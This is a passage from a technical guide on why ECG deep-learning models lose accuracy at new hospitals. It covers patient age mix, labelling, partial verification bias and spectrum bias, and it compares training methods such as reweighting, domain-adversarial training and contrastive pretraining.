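A model can perform worse at a new hospital even when that hospital belongs to the health system that supplied the training data. This happened at Morningside, where the AUROC for mitral regurgitation fell by 0.07. Scores barely changed for Alberta, Long Island and the vision transformer's three held-out sites, which were also in the same systems as their training hospitals. The Boston model kept its score even when tested in another country.

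Models often lose little performance at a new hospital when the condition is about as common there as in the original data. The share of patients with a low ejection fraction was 7.9% in the four-institution US test and 7.8% in the original Mayo data, though the cut-offs differed. In the Russian study it was 0.6%. A change in prevalence alone does not affect the AUROC, so a large difference in prevalence is better read as a sign that the patients differ in other ways too. Performance can still drop when prevalence is similar, as in the two Mount Sinai tests, where aortic stenosis was almost equally common (7.1% and 7.3%).

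Training on labels from an objective test doesn't seem to stop a model from performing worse at new hospitals either. The low-ejection-fraction studies all took their labels from heart scans, both where scores fell and where they didn't, and the largest loss was on an MRI label. The Alberta model was trained on diagnosis codes, which are much less objective, but it transferred well within the province. Consistent labelling may matter more. Carter and colleagues reviewed each hospital's written procedure for measuring ejection fraction before admitting it to the study, and they accepted only values from one ultrasound method.

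The amount of training data doesn't separate the models that held up at other hospitals from those that did worse. The vision transformer trained on 10,142 patients and held up, while the hypertrophy model trained on about 34,000 people and had the largest fall in performance. Training on more varied patients may help, but the Boston model trained on patients from only one hospital and did well at three others. Nobody has published the age, sex or illness of the patients behind Yagi's four models, so outsiders can't tell whether Boston's were more varied than Keio's.

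A model can score low on ECGs from other hospitals because the task is hard, even if it scored about as low at the hospital where it was trained. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence-Based Electrocardiography for the Detection of Heart Diseases* (Barboza, Ramirez-Teran and colleagues, 2026) cites a model for coronary artery disease that was trained on more than 760,000 ECGs and had AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.78 in three external cohorts. These scores may be low because the disease leaves little trace in the ECG, so the internal AUROC is needed to tell how much performance fell.

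The clearest pattern is that AUROCs were lower in population studies than among patients who had a heart scan in ordinary care. Among those patients, every low-ejection-fraction model in the tables had an overall external AUROC between 0.85 and 0.92. The two tests in population studies gave 0.82 and 0.78, though the second was for hypertrophy. People in population studies are less likely to have advanced disease, which may make their cases harder to detect. Two studies are thin evidence for this, and the Russian one, which gave 0.82, had only 26 cases. By a standard approximation, the 95% confidence interval for its AUROC is about 0.72 to 0.92.

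Newer models still have this problem. The 2026 tests for low ejection fraction found changes of about 0.01 or less, smaller than the losses from 2021 to 2023. However, all of these tests used hospital patients, and all but the Japanese one took place in the United States. The hypertrophy study is also from 2026, as is the study in which three foundation models lost 0.13 to 0.21 on footballers.

### Which tests reach publication

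Results from cleared models come from a selected group, because regulators favour models that meet their performance targets. According to Innolitics' *Low Ejection Fraction AI-ECG Algorithm* (2023), a copy of the US regulator's file, the commercial Mayo device had to exceed 80% for both sensitivity and specificity, and the regulator cleared it in September 2023. *Translating Deep Learning to Clinical Practice*, by Hakim, Lee and colleagues, describes a second cleared model that had a sensitivity of 85.8% and a specificity of 83.0% on independent patients. A company whose model missed its target would have less reason to publish the result.

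Carter and colleagues registered their study, fixed the model and its cut-off in advance, and reported the rejected ECGs. But Anumana, which makes the model, paid for the study, and several of the researchers stand to gain from the product. Published tests of commercial models therefore probably give too favourable a picture of how an untested model would perform, even if their figures are correct.

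Pooling the studies doesn't remove this bias. Barboza and colleagues combined five tests for low ejection fraction, with 101,875 patients, and found a sensitivity of 86% and a specificity of 79%. Their review leaves out the Russian test and the Keio model, two of the clearest losses in performance on this task. One of the five tests had only 100 patients, six of them with the condition, and the model classified all of them correctly. Removing that study barely changed the pooled result because the other four were much larger.

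Across all heart conditions, Barboza and colleagues rated 13 of 20 studies at high risk of bias and three at low risk. Small studies reported systematically different accuracy from large ones. Leaving poor results unpublished can cause this, but so can testing different diseases at different cut-offs, as these studies did.

Researchers also describe similar changes in different words. Vaid and colleagues write that their models had "little change in performance", although one model's AUROC fell from 0.88 to 0.81. Tarabanis and colleagues say that accuracy was maintained in Greece, although it fell by 0.04, while Yagi and colleagues call the Keio model's external validity "poor" after falls of 0.04 to 0.07. The two AUROCs, their confidence intervals and the number of excluded ECGs, all taken from the results, are therefore a better basis for comparing models than the adjectives in the abstract.

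## Work out which difference caused a fall in performance

Yagi and colleagues suspected that noise reduction in the ECG machines explained why their Keio model did worse in the United States, but they had no data to check this. A team with patient-level data from both hospitals can usually investigate further. Age and sex are good differences to check first because almost every dataset records them. Labels, machines and severity take more work to compare.

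### How age and sex change the ECG

Palhares, Marcolino and colleagues (2017), in *Normal limits of the electrocardiogram derived from a large database*, measured 486,014 ECGs from primary care patients in Brazil. They excluded ECGs with major abnormalities and people who took medication or reported conditions such as high blood pressure or diabetes. The differences in the table are therefore between apparently healthy people. The PR interval runs from the start of the P wave to the start of the QRS complex.

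| | Men 20–29 | Men 80–89 | Women 20–29 | Women 80–89 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median PR interval (ms) | 148 | 164 | 142 | 156 |
| PR interval that 2% exceed (ms) | 200 | 246 | 192 | 232 |
| Median electrical axis | 59° | 15° | 56° | 15° |
| Axis that 2% fall below | −20° | −62° | −5° | −51° |
| Median QRS duration (ms) | 96 | 94 | 88 | 88 |
| Median heart rate | 65 | 68 | 73 | 73 |

Doctors usually diagnose first-degree AV block when the PR interval is above 200 ms and left axis deviation when the axis is below −30°. Many healthy people in their eighties cross one of these limits, so a network that treats these patterns as disease will raise more false alarms at a hospital with older patients. ECGs also differ enough by sex that a network described in *Electrocardiographic sex index* distinguished men's from women's with an AUROC of 0.947 at the hospital that trained it and 0.916 on external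 data.

Age also changes the chance of disease. According to *An Artificial Intelligence Analysis of Electrocardiograms for the Clinical Diagnosis*, aortic stenosis affects 2% of people over 65 and 12% of those over 75.

### Heart-failure prediction at Stanford

In *Race, Sex and Age Disparities in the Performance of ECG Deep Learning*, Kaur, Hughes and colleagues (2023) trained a network to predict who would develop heart failure within five years. The ECGs came from 290,252 Stanford patients, and the test set had 160,312 of them. Heart failure developed in 8.7% of patients aged 40 or under and 35.6% of those over 80.

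| Test patients | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Aged 0–40 | 0.80 |
| Over 80 | 0.66 |
| Women / men | 0.78 / 0.77 |
| Four largest racial and ethnic groups, all ages | 0.77 to 0.79 |
| Black patients aged 0–40 | 0.69 (95% CI 0.64 to 0.75) |
| Other groups aged 0–40 | 0.80 to 0.82 |

A hospital that tested this network only on people over 80 would get an AUROC of about 0.66, even if its machines, labels and patients matched Stanford's in every other way. The AUROC for all ages is higher partly because it includes pairs that are easy to rank, such as an 85-year-old who develops heart failure and a 30-year-old who doesn't.

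Kaur and colleagues tried training on equal numbers from each racial group, training separate models by race and by age, and giving the network age, sex and race as inputs. None of these significantly raised the AUROC in the weaker groups, although the first two reduced the amount of training data. They think the age gap most likely arises because the ECGs of healthy and ill people differ more clearly at younger ages. To explain the result for young Black women, they point to harmless ECG patterns that would look dangerous in white patients, who made up 57% of the cohort.

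Lowering the cut-off for young Black women from 0.20 to 0.15 raised sensitivity by 21 percentage points and PPV by 3. PPV normally drops when the cut-off is lowered, so the rise may be due to chance in a small group.

### Groups that are harder everywhere

Other models show similar age gaps. *Artificial intelligence bias in the prediction and detection of cardiovascular disease*, a review, cites a valve-disease model with an AUROC of 0.81 in patients aged 18 to 60 and 0.73 in those over 80. *A Vision Transformer for ECG-Based Detection of Left Ventricular Systolic Dysfunction* reports an AUROC of 0.918 in patients under 60 and 0.878 overall. With one cut-off for all ages, specificity fell from 89.3% under 60 to 72.3% over 75, while sensitivity rose from 80.0% to 86.6%. The network evidently gives older people higher scores, whether they are ill or not. Moving it to a hospital with older patients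 would therefore raise its sensitivity and lower its specificity.

The gap also depends on the condition. *Wearable Single-Lead ECG Detects Fine-Grained Structural Heart Disease Through Echo-Report Supervision* (2026) reports that performance declined with age for most conditions and suggests that slow conduction and atrial fibrillation obscure the signs of disease in older hearts. The AUROC for a widened aorta was 0.82 in people under 50 and 0.62 in those aged 50 to 64. For weak pumping of the left ventricle, it rose slightly between the same age groups, from 0.91 to 0.94.

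If unbalanced training data were the main cause of gaps between groups, training on one group alone should widen those gaps considerably. Hsieh, Agrawal and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence electrocardiography for left ventricular systolic dysfunction demonstrates preserved performance*, tested this for sex and race, using the same number of ECGs each time. On women, a model trained only on men had an AUROC of 0.88, and one trained only on women had 0.86. On Black patients, a model trained only on white patients had an AUROC of 0.93, and one trained only on non-white patients had 0.91. But all the models started from a network pretrained on 983,200 ECGs from several mixed datasets, so none had seen only one group. The researchers also didn't vary the age mix.

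*Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) explains that even a model that is the best possible for every group usually won't score equally well in all of them. A low AUROC among the over-80s at a new hospital therefore suggests a problem only if the model scored higher among the over-80s at the training hospital.

### Splitting up a fall in sensitivity

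Suppose a team trains a model at site A to find signs of an old heart attack, as labelled by A's cardiologists, and tests it at site B. Sensitivity falls from 0.864 to 0.74.

| | Cases at A | Found | Sensitivity | Cases at B | Found | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 60 | 600 | 552 | 0.92 | 100 | 88 | 0.88 |
| 60 and over | 400 | 312 | 0.78 | 400 | 282 | 0.705 |
| All | 1,000 | 864 | 0.864 | 500 | 370 | 0.74 |

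The model is weaker in older patients at both sites, and B has more of them. To find out how much this matters, the team applies A's sensitivities to B's age mix:

0.20 × 0.92 + 0.80 × 0.78 = 0.808

The age mix therefore explains 0.864 − 0.808 = 0.056 of the fall and leaves 0.068.

The team can also standardise the other way, by applying B's sensitivities to A's age mix. That gives 0.60 × 0.88 + 0.40 × 0.705 = 0.810, so the age mix accounts for 0.070 of the fall and everything else for 0.054. The two answers differ because the gap in sensitivity between the age groups is 0.14 at A and 0.175 at B. *Causal Attribution of Model Performance Gaps in Medical Imaging Under Distribution Shifts* (2025) describes the same problem for brain scans, where each cause's share depends on the order in which the analyst changes the causes. One solution is to average over the orders, which here gives 0.063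 for age and 0.061 for everything else. The method in *Why did the Model Fail?* (2022) also produces shares that add up to the whole change.

Adjusting sensitivity for age requires the age mix of people with the condition, and adjusting specificity requires the age mix of people without it. Averaging the AUROCs of the age groups doesn't work, because an AUROC compares pairs of people, one with the condition and one without, and many pairs combine a younger person with an older one. *Revisiting Performance Claims for Chest X-Ray Models Using Clinical Context* (2025) derives weighted versions of these metrics. Each patient's weight is how common such patients are in the target population divided by how common they are in the test data. For the AUROC, each pair's weight is the product of its two patients' weights.

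Two age bands are crude, since most of B's older patients might be over 80 and most of A's in their sixties. The next step is to match each case at B with a case at A of the same sex and nearly the same age. If the model detects about 81% of the matched cases from A, finer differences in age and sex explain no more of the fall. This is a common outcome. *Deep Survival Analysis from Adult and Pediatric Electrocardiograms* (2024) tested models that use ECGs to predict death across three cohorts and found that age and sex didn't sufficiently explain the gaps between sites. Matching also can't make the outcomes alike. In *Rethinking external validation for the target population* (2026), a model trained on data from four hospitals still did worse at a fifth after the researchers matched the patients on every predictor.

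A's cardiologists then re-read B's 500 cases and a random sample of its negatives, without seeing the labels. Suppose they reject 25 of the cases, all in patients aged 60 or over, and find no new cases among the negatives. The model had missed 22 of the 25 rejected cases, so its sensitivity at B rises to 367/475, or 0.773. A's sensitivities predict 0.809 for the remaining cases, so a gap of 0.037 remains.

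Finally, B's machines remove frequencies above 40 Hz. The team applies the same filter to A's recordings and tests the model on them again. If sensitivity drops from 0.78 to 0.76 in A's older patients and stays the same in the younger ones, the filter accounts for another 0.016 of the fall.

| Cause | Part of the fall | Still unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| Age mix | 0.056 | 0.068 |
| Labelling | 0.031 | 0.037 |
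| Filter | 0.016 | 0.021 |

The remaining 0.021 could be because B's patients had smaller heart attacks. It could also be chance, since the standard error of these differences is about 0.026.

The direction of a change can sometimes rule out a cause. *Artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiography from scientific research to clinical application* cites a model for predicting death whose specificity fell from 75.8% at an academic medical centre to 32.8% in UK Biobank. A difference in prevalence alone can't cause this fall, and volunteers who are healthier than hospital patients should have raised specificity. Age, ECG machines and the cut-off are more plausible causes.

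### Changing only the age mix in PTB-XL

The invented example assumes that a change in age mix alone can lower performance, and Blaas and colleagues tested this on real ECGs. They trained a residual network on PTB-XL to recognise four groups of abnormality: conduction faults, heart attacks, hypertrophy, and changes in the ST segment and T wave (the part of the trace after the QRS complex). They then drew new test sets in which the share of patients over 74 rose from 25%, as in the training data, to as much as 90%.

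Every test ECG came from the same dataset, so the machines and the labelling process stayed the same. The researchers also confirmed by counting that each abnormality was about as common within each age group as before. They repeated the sampling 10,000 times for each of 100 trained networks.

As the patients got older, the AUROC fell for every group of abnormalities except conduction faults, and accuracy fell for all four groups. Part of the fall in accuracy comes from prevalence. Hypertrophy, for example, is more common in older people, so the accuracy of a baseline that ignores the ECG drops from 88% to 84%. Giving the network the patient's age brought small, inconsistent gains for heart attacks and conduction faults.

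Blaas and colleagues expected age to help because they assume that the disease causes the ECG trace, so the same trace can mean a different risk at 40 and at 80. They suggest that age added little because the disease affects the trace much more strongly than age affects the chance of disease. The ECG explained only 64% of the variation in age, so the small gain wasn't because the network could already read age from the trace.

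Another possible explanation is that PTB-XL's labels come from reports on the ECG, so by Castro and colleagues' test the trace causes the label. If cardiologists read a trace the same way whatever the patient's age, knowing the age adds nothing. Whether the trace causes the label or the reverse also determines which accuracy figures should carry over to a new hospital. *Transportability of Prognostic Markers* (2025) contrasts the assumption that sensitivity and specificity stay the same with the assumption that the predictive values do. For a useful test, they can't both hold if the prevalence differs.

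The experiment can't show which explanation is right, or whether the network could have done better on older patients. That would require comparing it with a network trained on the older population, as the researchers did in their simulations. PTB-XL would leave only about 3,500 ECGs for training one, which they considered too few. Since they changed only the age mix, the most likely reason for the fall is that older patients' ECGs are harder to classify.

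### Changing only the disease spectrum

*Spectrum bias in algorithms derived by artificial intelligence* (Tseng, Shelly-Cohen and colleagues, 2021) describes a similar experiment with severity, using 258,607 Mayo Clinic patients who had an ECG and a heart ultrasound. One network learned to tell patients with severe aortic stenosis from all others, including those with mild or moderate stenosis. The other learned to tell severe stenosis from none, after the researchers had removed everyone with mild or moderate stenosis or certain other valve diseases.

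| | Tested on the whole spectrum | Tested on the extremes |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the whole spectrum | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| Trained on the extremes | 0.86 | 0.91 |

The AUROC of the network trained on the extremes fell by 0.05 when the test included the patients whom the researchers had removed, although the hospital, the machines and the definition of severe stenosis were the same. Its sensitivity hardly changed (84% to 83%), but its specificity fell from 84% to 73%. The added patients all count as negative, and many of them have ECGs that resemble those of severe cases. The smaller training set didn't explain the difference between the networks, because the whole-spectrum network still scored 0.87 when the researchers cut its training data to the same size.

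The two networks performed almost equally well when tested on the whole spectrum of cases. Training on clear-cut cases did little harm here, but testing on them gave a misleading AUROC of 0.91. A team that sees an AUROC of 0.91 fall to 0.86 at a new hospital should therefore check which patients the original test excluded.

Sensitivity also depends on how severe the cases are. *External assessment of an artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiogram for aortic stenosis detection* notes that an earlier Mayo model for moderate or severe stenosis missed 17% of severe cases and 32% of moderate ones. At those rates, its sensitivity would be 0.785 at a hospital where 70% of the cases are severe and 0.725 where 30% are. If both hospitals record severity, a team can standardise for it in the same way as for age.

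### When only some patients have labels

Scanning only some patients can distort both a model's measured accuracy and a condition's apparent prevalence. *Correcting for partial verification bias in diagnostic accuracy studies* (2025) describes how accuracy is distorted when patients flagged by a test are more likely to get the confirming test.

In a hypothetical group of 10,000 patients, 300 have a condition, and a model detects it with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.90. It flags 240 of the ill patients and 970 of the healthy ones. Doctors scan everyone it flags and a tenth of the rest. Among the unflagged patients they scan, they find 6 of the 60 cases the model missed and confirm that 873 patients are healthy. Among all scanned patients, sensitivity appears to be 240/246, or 0.98, and specificity 873/1,843, or 0.47. At a hospital that scans everyone, the same model would have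 a measured sensitivity of 0.80, so the team would see an apparent fall of 0.18 even though the model's true sensitivity was the same at both hospitals.

Counting each scanned but unflagged patient ten times corrects the figures because the chance of a scan is known. *Design-Based Validation Method of EHR Algorithms to Address Partial Verification Bias* (2026) tested this in 162 simulated scenarios. Ignoring the unequal checking overstated sensitivity by 0.129 on average and understated specificity by 0.381. Reviewing a random sample of unflagged patients and weighting them reduced the error in sensitivity to about 0.005.

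In most ECG datasets, doctors ordered the scans without seeing a model's output, so the distortion is usually smaller. But doctors tend to scan patients who show the same signs of illness that a model picks up. *Prediction of Left Ventricular Systolic Dysfunction Using an Artificial Intelligence-Based Electrocardiogram Analysis*, a 2026 study in an emergency department, found a low ejection fraction in 11.7% of patients and attributed the high figure partly to selective scanning. *N-terminal Pro-B-Type Natriuretic Peptide (NT-proBNP) Versus Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Electrocardiography* reviewed 11 studies of heart-failure diagnosis and rated three at high risk of bias because they included only patients with a scan.

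Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, deal with selective labels and a different patient mix together. Their method estimates a model's average error at a new hospital that has no labels at all. In its simplest form, each labelled patient at the old hospital gets the weight

weight = (how common such patients are at the new hospital / how common at the old one) × (1 / chance that such a patient was tested)

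A type of patient that is twice as common at the new hospital, and that doctors tested half the time, gets a weight of four. Weights like these can be very unstable, so the full method also trains a second model to predict the size of the error from a patient's characteristics. It averages these predictions over the new hospital's patients and uses the weighted patients only to correct that average.

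The method was tested on intensive-care records from several US hospitals. With simulated outcomes, for which the true error was known, it had the least bias at the three hospitals whose patients differed from the training hospital's. Methods that corrected for only one of the two problems could be badly wrong. With real laboratory results, the methods sometimes disagreed, and there was no way to tell which was right because the untested patients had no results.

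The estimate assumes that doctors chose whom to test using only recorded information, and that patients with the same characteristics have the same risk at both hospitals. When the researchers broke either assumption, every method became biased. The second assumption helps diagnose a fall in performance because the method predicts the error that a different patient mix and selective testing alone would cause. If labels from the new hospital later show a larger error, something else has changed too.

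The method would be difficult to use with whole ECG traces. It needs patients at the new hospital to resemble some at the old one, but Leinonen and colleagues' network could identify the source of 97% of recordings, so the weights would be close to zero for most patients and very large for a few. Characteristics such as age, sex and reason for the ECG are more practical, but they leave out much of what doctors consider when they order a scan.

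### Causes that can't be separated

Site B recorded all its patients on its own machines and had its own readers label the ECGs, so comparing A and B isn't enough to separate the effects of patients, machines and labelling. Milder disease and a stronger filter can lower the model's scores in the same way, as at Hillview.

Methods that divide a fall among its causes don't solve this. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) separates a change in the patients from a change in how labels relate to patients by comparing errors on the kinds of patient that both sites have. If site B has many patients over 90 and site A has none, we can't tell from the data whether A's cardiologists would have labelled them differently. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) tests which subgroups the model got worse on, then looks for a variable that explains the decline. It flags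 a variable as potentially important unless a test rejects it as an explanation. Tests rarely reject anything with a small hospital's data, so the method may flag several variables that have nothing to do with the fall.

Separating the causes requires data in which only one of them varies. Recording the same 100 patients on both hospitals' machines isolates the effect of the machines, and having both groups of cardiologists read the same ECGs isolates the effect of the labelling. Old records sometimes allow a similar comparison. If hospital B replaced its machines one year but kept its readers and referral rules, comparing the model's sensitivity just before and just after the change gives a fair estimate of the machines' effect.

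## Train a model that carries over between hospitals

Once a team knows which differences between hospitals hurt its model, it can try to train a better one. The options below are ordered roughly by the resources they need, from least to most. A fair comparison tests each option against plain pooled training, in which the same network learns from the ECGs of all the training sources mixed together, and tests both versions on a source left out of training. In the ECG comparisons published so far, special methods have rarely done clearly better than pooled training.

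### Reweight the ECGs

Site-balanced sampling picks a site at random and then one of its ECGs, so each source in the five-source collection would supply 20% of the training examples. The network would see the same few CPSC recordings so often that it might memorise the patients. A compromise is to pick sites in proportion to the square root of their size. CPSC then supplies 11% of the examples, and each of its recordings is drawn 2.7 times as often as one from Chapman-Ningbo, compared with seven times as often under site-balanced sampling.

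Balancing the sites doesn't remove the hospital shortcut, because atrial fibrillation would still appear in 22% of the CPSC examples and 3% of the Shandong ones. To remove it, a team can weight each ECG by

weight = share of the label in the whole collection / share of the label at that site

Atrial fibrillation appears in 5.7% of the whole collection, which gives these weights:

| | ECGs with atrial fibrillation | ECGs without it |
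|---|---|---|
| CPSC | 0.25 | 1.22 |
| Shandong | 1.97 | 0.97 |

After weighting, the prevalence is 5.7% at both sources, so knowing the source no longer helps to predict the label. Discarding ECGs can also match prevalence, but weighting keeps all the data. A network with 17 labels needs 17 sets of weights, one for each term of the loss. The method assumes that the label means the same thing at every site and that every site has ECGs both with and without it. The model's probabilities will reflect a prevalence of 5.7%, so they need recalibrating for each hospital.

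There is little ECG evidence on whether balancing the training data by hospital helps on its own. Balancing by patient group has a poor record, since training on equal numbers from each racial group in the Stanford heart-failure study didn't significantly improve results for the groups where the model performed worse.

Weighting can also allow for labels that a hospital never recorded. For *An Electrocardiogram Foundation Model Built on over 10 Million Recordings*, Li, Aguirre and colleagues (2024) trained ECGFounder on the Harvard-Emory database. Cardiologists rarely list every finding, so an absent label may be an omission. If the network gives an absent label a probability p, the usual penalty, −ln(1 − p), grows without limit as p approaches 1. Li and colleagues used (1.5 − p)p² instead, which levels off at 0.5. An absent label therefore barely affects training when the network is confident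 that the finding is present. This helps when the network is right, but it also means that training does little to correct confident false positives.

### Standardise the signal, or vary it

Resampling every recording to the same rate, filtering out the same frequencies and using the same voltage scale take little effort and remove the crudest differences between machines. This approach relies on the assumption that what remains is the heart's signal. Khattak and colleagues kept frequencies between 0.5 and 100 Hz, removed mains hum, resampled to 400 measurements per second and converted everything to millivolts, but their network still separated ECGs by recording device.

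Stronger standardisation can remove information that doctors use. Ballas and Diou (2023), in *Towards Domain Generalization for ECG and EEG Classification*, rescaled each recording to between −1 and 1. Every model they trained had an F1 score of zero for "low QRS voltages", which is defined by the signal's size. The rescaling is a plausible cause, though the models also scored zero for T-wave inversion, which doesn't depend on the signal's overall size.

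Augmentation takes the opposite approach and adds variation during training, for instance by cropping recordings at random, adding noise or hiding some leads, so that the network can't rely on anything these changes disturb. This works only if the changes resemble the real differences between hospitals.

The clearest ECG example concerns devices that record one lead instead of twelve. Coppola and colleagues adapted seven published foundation models to twelve-lead ECGs from PTB-XL, then applied them without retraining to recordings from a handheld device and a chest patch. Their AUROCs ranged from 0.41 to 0.81 on the handheld recordings and from 0.48 to 0.70 on the patch recordings. Coppola and colleagues' own model, pretrained on randomly chosen leads, scored 0.88 and 0.82. Removing the random choice of leads lowered its AUROC on development data by 0.02 to 0.04. Filling the missing leads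 with zeros, instead of leaving them out of the input, lowered AUROC by about 0.06, so the design of the input mattered more than the random choice of leads.

### Pool more sites

Adding more ECGs from the same hospitals helps only up to a point. In the master's thesis *Enhancing Cross-Hospital Generalizability of Deep Learning Models in ECG Classification* (University of Turku), Bektanov (2025) trained Leinonen and colleagues' residual network on four of the five sources and tested it on the fifth. When CPSC was the test source, the AUROC was 0.91 after training on 18,256 ECGs and 0.90 after training on 73,024. When Shandong was the test source, it was 0.93 after training on 3,005 ECGs and 0.95 after training on about 15,000 or more.

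Adding hospitals to the training data gives the network more kinds of patients and machines to learn from, but also more chances to learn which hospital is which. Khattak and colleagues measured both effects in a study of contrastive pretraining.

Contrastive pretraining needs no diagnoses. The network turns each ECG into a list of numbers, called features (256 of them in this study), and learns to give two ECGs from the same patient similar features and ECGs from different patients dissimilar ones. For each ECG in a batch, the loss is

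loss = −ln [ exp(s₊ / τ) / Σ exp(sₖ / τ) ]

Here s₊ is the similarity between the ECG and the same patient's other ECG, and the sum runs over the similarities sₖ between the ECG and every other ECG in the batch, including s₊. The temperature τ controls how heavily the most similar ECGs count. To lower the loss, the network has to raise s₊ relative to the other similarities.

Each batch contained two ECGs from each of 512 patients, so every ECG was compared with 1,023 others. If the network can't tell any of them apart, the loss is ln 1,023, or 6.93. Suppose it learns only to recognise the cohort, so that ECGs from other cohorts drop out of the sum. In a randomly mixed batch, about 35% of the patients are Brazilian, so a Brazilian ECG is compared with only about 355 others and its loss falls to 5.87. Only 10% are from Boston, so the loss for a Boston ECG falls to 4.67. The network can therefore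 lower its loss by recognising the machine, without learning anything about hearts. If the whole batch comes from one cohort, recognising the cohort doesn't lower the loss.

### What the CAPE study found

Khattak and colleagues pretrained their model, CAPE, on 5.2 million ECGs from Boston, Nashville, Shanghai and Brazil, first on each cohort separately and then on all four. They froze the features and trained small networks on them to predict age and sex, which every cohort includes.

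In the first experiment, they trained each small network on 10,000 ECGs from one cohort and tested it on 2,000 others from the same cohort. Averaged over five cohorts, the pooled model did best, with an error of 7.86 years for age and an AUROC of 0.955 for sex. The models pretrained on a single cohort had errors of 8.19 to 8.40 years and AUROCs of 0.924 to 0.942. The Boston model beat the Brazilian one on both tasks although Boston had less than a third as many patients, perhaps because its patients were sicker and so had more varied ECGs.

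In the second experiment, they trained the small networks only on Boston ECGs and tested them elsewhere. With the pooled features, the AUROC for sex on the Brazilian cohort fell to 0.598 (95% confidence interval 0.567 to 0.630). They then repeated the pretraining on the same four cohorts but built each batch from a single cohort, and the AUROC rose to 0.927. The paper's results table gives slightly different figures from its text:

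| Test cohort | Age error, mixed batches | Age error, single-cohort batches | Sex AUROC, mixed batches | Sex AUROC, single-cohort batches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 7.9 years | 7.8 | 0.939 | 0.937 |
| Brazil | 24.2 | 8.0 | 0.600 | 0.935 |
| Shanghai | 14.3 | 7.4 | 0.659 | 0.942 |
| UK Biobank | 5.8 | 5.9 | 0.974 | 0.977 |
| PTB-XL | 7.8 | 7.7 | 0.937 | 0.947 |

An error of 24 years is worse than guessing the same age for every Brazilian patient, which would miss by about 15 years on average. In plots of the features from mixed batches, most cohorts formed separate clusters, and the Brazilian ECGs formed two, matching the two types of machine used there. The Boston features used to train the classifier probably included nothing like the Brazilian ones, so its predictions were close to arbitrary. Results also varied widely across the ten repeated runs.

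Performance collapsed on Brazil and Shanghai, which were in the pretraining data, but held up on UK Biobank and PTB-XL, which weren't. This fits the explanation, because pretraining had rewarded the network for separating Brazil and Shanghai from Boston. But UK Biobank also formed its own cluster in the plots, so separate clusters don't always mean that a classifier will fail.

Single-cohort batches lowered the AUROC in Boston by only 0.002, so any team that pretrains this way on data from several hospitals should consider them. The study tested one pretraining method on age and sex, with no diagnoses, and didn't fine-tune the features. It therefore doesn't show that pooling harms models trained in other ways.

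The three foundation models in the study of footballers' ECGs did transfer well to the same Brazilian network. They had been adapted with labelled ECGs from several hospitals in three countries, whereas Khattak and colleagues' classifiers were trained on labels only from Boston. This suggests that pooling labelled ECGs as well as unlabelled ones helps models transfer, but the models and tasks differed too much to be sure that the labels were the reason.

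### Penalise features that reveal the site

Domain generalisation methods try to make a network ignore the site. The best known is domain-adversarial training, which adds a second output that predicts the source of each ECG. That output learns to recognise the source, while the layers it shares with the diagnostic output learn to make this harder. The shared layers minimise

diagnosis loss − λ × source loss

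where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The method assumes that useful features look the same at every site, which is false when the label mix differs. A perfect detector of atrial fibrillation would itself help to tell CPSC from Shandong, so a strong penalty pushes the network to discard it.

Bektanov compared this method with plain pooled training, leaving out each source in turn. The table shows the macro-averaged AUROC with all the training data and λ = 0.05, a value taken from an earlier paper.

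| Source left out | Pooled training | Domain-adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| CPSC | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Georgia | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| PTB | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Chapman-Ningbo | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Shandong | 0.95 | 0.96 |

The gains of 0.01 and 0.02 are small enough to be chance, since the pooled model's own score on CPSC moved between 0.89 and 0.91 when Bektanov changed the amount of training data. They also shrank when he chose λ properly, using validation data from the training hospitals. The AUROC was then 0.91 on CPSC and 0.94 on Shandong, below the pooled model's 0.95. Every λ from 0.01 to 1 had scored 0.96 or 0.97 on the validation data, so he couldn't tell from those scores which would work best at a new hospital. Leave-source-out validation would have been a better guide. With λ at 1,000, the AUROC on CPSC fell to 0.60.

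He also tried MixStyle, which blends the mean and spread of each feature in one ECG with those of another. It assumes that sites differ mainly in these statistics. On Shandong it scored 0.94, and 0.92 after tuning, so it was worse than pooled training.

*HeartBeatAI* (Gupta, Panwar and Roy, 2026) appears to contradict this. It combined MixStyle with a different network and reported a mean F1 of 0.56 on left-out sources, against 0.40 for a version without either change and 0.32 for a basic network. Nearly all the gain over 0.40 comes from the Chapman data, where F1 rose from 0.24 to 0.87. Without Chapman, the mean is 0.46 with both changes and 0.45 with neither.

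Even the Chapman gain is doubtful. The Chapman data contain only two of the seven labels, normal rhythm and atrial fibrillation. The basic network's overall F1 there was 0.16, but its F1 for atrial fibrillation was 0.73, so an average over the two labels would be at least 0.36. The new model's overall F1 of 0.87 would be impossible if the five absent labels counted as zero. The two overall scores therefore seem to have been averaged in different ways.

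Ballas and Diou tested four other methods from computer vision. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) and CORAL make the distributions of features more alike across sources. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) aims to learn features for which the same classifier works best at every source, and representation self-challenging (RSC) suppresses the features that the network relies on most. They trained on CPSC and German ECGs and tested on ECGs from Georgia and St Petersburg. The table gives the mean F1 over 24 labels. The scores for individual labels show that the paper's tables swap the two networks' averages, so the table here lists each average under the correct network.

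| Method | Larger network | Smaller network |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| MMD | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| CORAL | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| RSC | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| IRM | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Ballas and Diou's multi-layer network | 0.23 | 0.22 |

None of the four borrowed methods clearly beat pooled training. IRM scored the same with both networks, and its scores came from only five common labels. This would happen if the model flagged those labels on every ECG, so its training probably failed. Ballas and Diou used the settings from the original computer-vision papers, and better tuning might have helped.

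Their own network, which feeds features from many layers directly to the classifier, did best at the new sources. It also did better on new patients from the training sources, scoring 0.40 against 0.31 for the larger pooled network. At the new sources, the multi-layer network kept 56% of its score and the pooled network kept 63%. The multi-layer network is a better ECG classifier, but the experiment doesn't show that it transfers better.

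### Fine-tune on local ECGs

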